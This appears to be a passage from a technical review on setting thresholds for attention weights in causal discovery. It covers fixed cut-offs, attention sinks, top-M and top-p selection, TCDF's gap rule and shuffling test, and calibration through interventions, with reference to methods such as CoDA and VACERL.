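Suppose we keep every input with an attention weight above 0.05. If five inputs have equal weights, each has a weight of 0.2 and all five pass. If 40 inputs have equal weights, each has a weight of 0.025 and none passes. The head weights its inputs equally in both cases, so the results differ only because the number of inputs does.

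Spriteworld has five inputs (four shapes and an action), so an equal share of attention is 0.2, and CoDA's cut-off of 0.05 was a quarter of that. Setting the cut-off at a quarter of an equal share would correct for the number of inputs. For 40 inputs, it would be about 0.006.

In the retest of CoDA, the cut-offs were close to an equal share in a task where a robot had to lift one of four cubes. If the robot, the action and each cube counted as separate inputs, there were six inputs and an equal share was 0.17. If all the weights were equal, the cut-off of 0.15 for CoDA's full mask would connect everything, while the cut-off of 0.2 for the action-only version would connect nothing.

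Duplicates cause a different error. Suppose a cause has a weight of 0.08, and we retrain the model on data that contains two copies of it, perhaps from two sensors. The new model can give each copy a weight of 0.04 and produce the same output, so both copies fall below the cut-off. If we instead add a copy to the input of the existing head without retraining, softmax gives each copy 0.08/1.08, or 0.074, and both pass.

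An attention sink can also push a cause below the cut-off. If a sink takes 0.7 of the weight and the other inputs keep their relative weights, a cause that would have had 0.15 without the sink has only 0.045, which is below a cut-off of 0.05. To select the same inputs as without the sink, we would have to lower the cut-off to 0.015. The sink's share can differ between heads and positions, so no single correction works for all of them.

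Multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers changes the scale again. Suppose each of five objects gives itself a weight of 0.84 and each of the others 0.04. In one layer, no connection between different objects passes a cut-off of 0.05. The entries between different objects rise to 0.072 after multiplying two such layers and 0.098 after three, both above the cut-off, so every object appears to influence every other. Entries that depend on a single route shrink instead, as in the earlier CoDA example, where two weights of 0.2 gave a score of 0.04.

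Applying a cut-off repeatedly over time also changes the error rates. In the kitchen experiments, Armengol Urpí and colleagues swapped stretches of several steps. An object qualified only if the robot's influence on it stayed at or below the cut-off throughout the stretch. Suppose an unaffected object has a 5% chance of exceeding the cut-off at each step. If these errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of being ruled out over 20 steps. But the same rule makes it less likely that an affected object will be swapped. If a real influence has a 20% chance of being missed at each step and lasts five steps, the chance of missing it at all five is only 0.03%. Errors at neighbouring steps are probably correlated, so the true effects would be smaller than these.

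### Why a high AUC does not supply a threshold

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten leaves AUC unchanged. But a cut-off of 0.05 would then have to become 0.005 to select the same variables.

Even if attention weights rank the objects perfectly within each scene, there may be no cut-off that works in all of them. Suppose one scene has five objects, and the cause has a weight of 0.4 while the others have 0.15 each. A second scene has 40 objects, and the cause has a weight of 0.1 while the others have 0.023 each. The AUC is 1 in each scene and 0.95 when the two are pooled. But a cut-off has to be below 0.1 to keep the cause in the second scene, and at least 0.15 to exclude the four irrelevant objects in the first.

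Precision at a fixed threshold also depends on the share of candidates that are true connections. A score with an AUC of about 0.98 might, at one threshold, keep 90% of true connections and 5% of false ones. If 500 of 1,000 candidates are true, it keeps 450 true connections and 25 false ones, for a precision of 0.95. If only 10 are true, it keeps 9 true connections and about 50 false ones, and precision falls to 0.15. This could explain why the entropy score of Seitzer and colleagues had a high AUC but a low F1 on the sliding task.

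Some applications can use a ranking directly. Seitzer and colleagues also ranked an agent's stored episodes by causal action influence and replayed each one during training with a probability proportional to one divided by its rank. With 100 episodes, the top one would have a 19% chance of being chosen and the bottom one 0.2%, so low-scoring episodes are replayed rarely but not discarded. In simulated robot tasks, agents reached 60% success 1.5 to 2.5 times faster than with a standard method that prioritises surprising experiences. CoDA cannot use a ranking this way because it has to decide whether to swap an object.

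### Top-M selection always fills its places

Top-M selection avoids several of the problems with a fixed threshold. Rescaling all the weights does not change the selected set, and an attention sink takes up only one of the M places. However, the rule always returns M items. If none of 20 inputs matters and M is 5, it returns five false positives, whereas a threshold could return an empty set.

The right number of inputs can also differ between states. Suppose the rule selects the top four inputs (M = 4) and the ranking is perfect. In a state with one true cause, three of the selected inputs are wrong. In a state with eight, all four are right but the rule misses the other four causes.

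After only four successful episodes, VACERL's transformer could not yet distinguish useful steps from useless ones in the key-and-door task. Top-M selection would still have chosen 70 steps as long as the episodes contained that many distinct ones, so the size of the set does not reveal this problem.

### How a dropped cause creates a false arrow

CoDA uses its set of connections directly, but VACERL passes its selected steps to a second procedure that learns a causal graph. If VACERL drops a step that causes two of the steps it keeps, the graph can contain an arrow between those two even though neither causes the other.

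Suppose an agent presses a switch in half of its episodes. Pressing the switch raises the probability that a lamp comes on from 0.1 to 0.8, and a moment later it does the same for the probability that a door opens. The lamp and the door do not affect each other.

| Data used | Chance that the door opens, lamp on | Chance that the door opens, lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Switch pressed | 0.80 | 0.80 |
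| Switch not pressed | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Switch dropped from the data | 0.72 | 0.23 |

If the switch is left out of the data, the door seems three times as likely to open when the lamp is on, even though the lamp does not help predict the door when the switch is included. The lamp also comes first, so a method that predicts later steps from earlier ones is likely to draw an arrow from the lamp to the door. An agent that gets a bonus for lighting the lamp might then learn to light it without using the switch, which would not open the door.

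The original data included the switch, but the selection step removed it, so researchers can check for this error. For each arrow in the graph, they can add the discarded variables back one at a time and see whether the dependence disappears. They can also use a graph-learning method that allows for hidden common causes, as ABCD does. That would avoid a definite false arrow but could not identify the switch as the cause.

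Dropping an intermediate step usually does less harm. If a key opens a door and the open door lets the agent reach a box, a graph without the door may have an arrow from the key straight to the box. The key does affect the box, so only the claim of a direct effect is wrong.

### When the selection shapes later data

VACERL alternates between selecting steps and collecting new episodes, so an early mistake can affect the data for later rounds. An agent earns the causal bonus only for steps in the graph. The adjustment for rarely seen steps does not help steps outside the graph, because Nguyen and colleagues count only the selected steps. The agent therefore earns no bonus for a step left out of the first selection until a later selection includes it.

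VACERL can still recover a missed step if that step is necessary for success. Every successful episode in the key-and-door task includes picking up the key, so the transformer may find this step the next time VACERL rebuilds the graph. The main risk is that the agent succeeds less often without a bonus for the key, which leaves fewer successful episodes to learn from.

An alternative route is easier to lose permanently. Suppose eight of the first ten successes use route A and two use route B, and all the selected steps lie on route A. The bonuses then favour route A. If 95 of the next 100 successes use it, route B's share of the stored episodes falls from 20% to about 6%, even if B is shorter. This makes the next selection even less likely to include B's steps.

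VACERL's robot experiments show how strongly the selection can affect exploration. The underlying agent normally chose 20% of its intermediate goals at random. Nguyen and colleagues replaced some of these with steps from the causal tree. In one run they examined closely, the average intermediate goal moved much closer to the target after the first graph, while the ordinary agent's goals converged slowly. The closer goals helped the agent learn sooner.

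Learning was worse when these steps replaced 90% of the random goals than when they replaced 70%. Only 2% of all goals were still random at the higher rate, compared with 6% at the lower one. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the agent then collected too few successful episodes to learn the next graph. They did not test this explanation separately, but it supports keeping part of the exploration independent of the current selection.

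### The largest gap and a shuffling test

The Temporal Causal Discovery Framework (TCDF) is a 2019 method for finding causes among time series such as stock returns. It sets its cut-off at a natural break in the scores instead of fixing it in advance, then checks each selected input.

TCDF trains one convolutional network per series to predict that series from its own past and the other series. Each network has a trainable attention score for every input series. These scores stay the same at every time step, unlike a transformer's attention weights. TCDF applies its cut-off to the raw scores, which need not sum to 1.

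The method sorts the scores and cuts at the largest gap. If the scores are 1.9, 1.8, 1.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the largest gap is between 1.2 and 0.4, so three series remain as possible causes. TCDF also restricts where the cut can fall:

- The cut-off must be at least 1, the value at which all the scores start before training.
- With more than five series, the gap must be in the upper half of the list, so at most about half of the series can pass.
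- The gap cannot come straight after the top score, so a strong cause does not exclude a weaker one.

TCDF requires the gap to be in the upper half, which assumes that most series are not causes. This 50% limit was chosen by experiment. The rule also normally keeps at least two series, even if none is a cause. Without the restriction on the first gap, the rule, applied to a transformer with a strong attention sink, would often select only the sink.

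The second stage can remove false positives. TCDF shuffles the values of one possible cause over time, runs the trained network again and measures the prediction error. Shuffling preserves the range of values, so the network is less likely to fail just because the input is unfamiliar. TCDF accepts the series as a cause if shuffling undoes at least 20% of the improvement from training. For example, if training lowered the error by 0.8, from 1.0 to 0.2, the error after shuffling must be at least 0.36.

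The 20% limit is also a fixed cut-off, and it can reject true causes when there are many of them. Suppose $m$ independent causes contribute equally to a sum that the network predicts perfectly, and the initial error equals the variance of the sum. Shuffling one cause then raises the error from zero to $2/m$ of its initial value. This is 40% with five causes, so each one passes, but below 20% with more than ten, so TCDF rejects them all.

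Shuffling a model's input, like other interventions on it, measures functional importance. It reveals an environmental cause only if the data include all the common causes. According to the TCDF paper, if a hidden series affects one variable after one step and another after four, TCDF can be expected to report a false arrow between the two with a delay of three steps. The shuffling test also cannot recover a cause that the gap rule has dropped, because TCDF tests only the series that pass the first stage.

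### Keeping a fixed share of the attention

Recent work on language models selects tokens by their combined weight to gain speed, since a head that reads fewer tokens loads less data from memory. *Twilight* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses top-p selection, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose weights add up to at least a chosen share $p$ of the total.

The number of tokens kept then depends on the weights. With $p = 0.9$, a head that gives one token a weight of 0.92 keeps only that token. A head with five equal weights keeps all five, and one with 40 equal weights keeps 36. A fixed number of tokens would be too many for the first head or too few for the last.

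A fixed token budget preserves very different shares of the attention in different texts. *Double-P* (2026) tested a budget of 8,192 tokens, a commonly recommended setting for an earlier selection method, on a collection of long texts. In 91.9% of the samples, the selected tokens received less than 95% of the attention. The model's answers may still have been correct in those cases.

Top-p selection also limits the change in a head's output. *Tactic* (2025) gives the bound

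$$\|o - \hat{o}\| \le 2(1-p)\max_j \|v_j\|$$

where $o$ is the original output, $\hat{o}$ is the output from the selected tokens, $p$ is the share of attention they receive and $v_j$ are the value vectors. Dropping the other tokens changes the output by at most $(1-p)$ times the longest value vector. Scaling up the remaining weights so that they sum to 1 can change it by the same amount again, which explains the factor of 2.

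The bound is most useful when all the value vectors have similar lengths. *Tactic* reports that they do in the language models it studied, but Kobayashi and colleagues found large differences in BERT. In the earlier example, inputs A, B and C had weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and values of 0.01, 1 and −3. Top-p selection with $p = 0.9$ keeps A and B and drops C, the input whose removal changes the output most. The change is 0.32, which is within the bound of 0.6 but more than three times the size of the original output.

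Lin and colleagues found that their method could remove up to 98% of redundant tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that top-p selection can preserve a language model's performance, but not that the selected tokens are the ones that matter. When $p$ is 0.9, top-p selection keeps 36 tokens from a head with 40 equal weights, even if none of them affects the answer. If a head gives 0.95 of its weight to an attention sink, it keeps only the sink.

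Top-p selection also needs more accurate weights than top-M selection because, as Lin and colleagues point out, adding up the weights requires their values, while choosing a fixed number of tokens requires only their order. *SPARTA* (2026), which describes a chip for running language models, notes that a varying number of tokens leads to irregular data movement. These drawbacks matter less in causal research, where the sets are small and speed is seldom the main concern.

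### Shuffled baselines and repeated training

A shuffled baseline shows how large an attention weight can get when an input contains no useful information. We could build one for a robot's action by swapping the recorded actions between unrelated transitions, retraining the transformer and recording the weights it gives to the action. A cut-off at the 95th percentile of these weights would keep about 5% of the useless inputs. None of the methods in the table sets its cut-off this way.

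Retraining is important because a model trained on the original data has learned to attend to actions, so it may give a large weight to a shuffled action that has nothing to do with the outcome.

A 5% error rate can be too high if there are many candidates. With 70 selected steps, VACERL's graph has 4,830 possible arrows, and if 5% of them passed by chance, the graph would gain about 240 false arrows. Shuffling also removes every link between the input and the outcome, causal or not. In the rain example, the umbrella count would easily beat its shuffled version, because it does help predict rain.

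Repeated training can detect errors that differ between models, such as those of the ten transformers that Armengol Urpí and colleagues trained on the same task. One way to reduce these errors is to keep only the inputs that pass the cut-off in at least eight of ten models. If the models' errors are independent, a useless input with a 30% chance of passing in each model is kept only 0.2% of the time, while a true cause with a 90% chance is kept 93% of the time.

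However, models trained on the same data may all learn the same false pattern, such as the correlations between unrelated objects in the kitchen demonstrations. If the models agree, the result does not depend on the random starting point, but the result could still be wrong. Retraining on data from different situations would be a better test, as long as some of those situations lack the false pattern.

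### Calibrating on a sample of interventions

We can also measure the true effects of a small sample of inputs and use them to choose the cut-off for the rest. We change each sampled input and record whether the outcome changes by more than an amount we care about. We can then choose the highest cut-off that keeps misses below a set limit, as suggested earlier for CoDA.

The sample has to include inputs with low weights, since those are the ones a cut-off can wrongly exclude. Suppose 10,000 inputs fall below a proposed cut-off and we test 300 of them at random. If none of the 300 has an effect, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the 10,000 do, which could still mean almost 100 missed inputs.

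Calibrating a cut-off takes many interventions when active connections are rare. In Hu and colleagues' worlds, at most 3% of possible connections were active, so finding 60 active ones by random testing would take about 2,000 interventions. If a cut-off kept all 60, we could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of active connections in similar data.

The best evidence for calibrating a threshold is the success of AT2, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues that uses ablations to learn how much to trust each attention head. This evidence is indirect because AT2 produces scores rather than a cut-off.

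A cut-off calibrated for one model may not work for another. Armengol Urpí and colleagues found differences between transformers which suggest that each newly trained one would need its own calibration. The causal action influence score was much more consistent, so a single calibration might have been enough for it.

Which variables a cut-off selects also depends on the type of intervention used to calibrate it. Changing a model's inputs calibrates the cut-off to select variables that affect the model's output, while changing the world or a simulator of it calibrates the cut-off to select causes in the environment. Calibrated attention is most useful when some experiments are possible but there are too many candidate variables to test them all.
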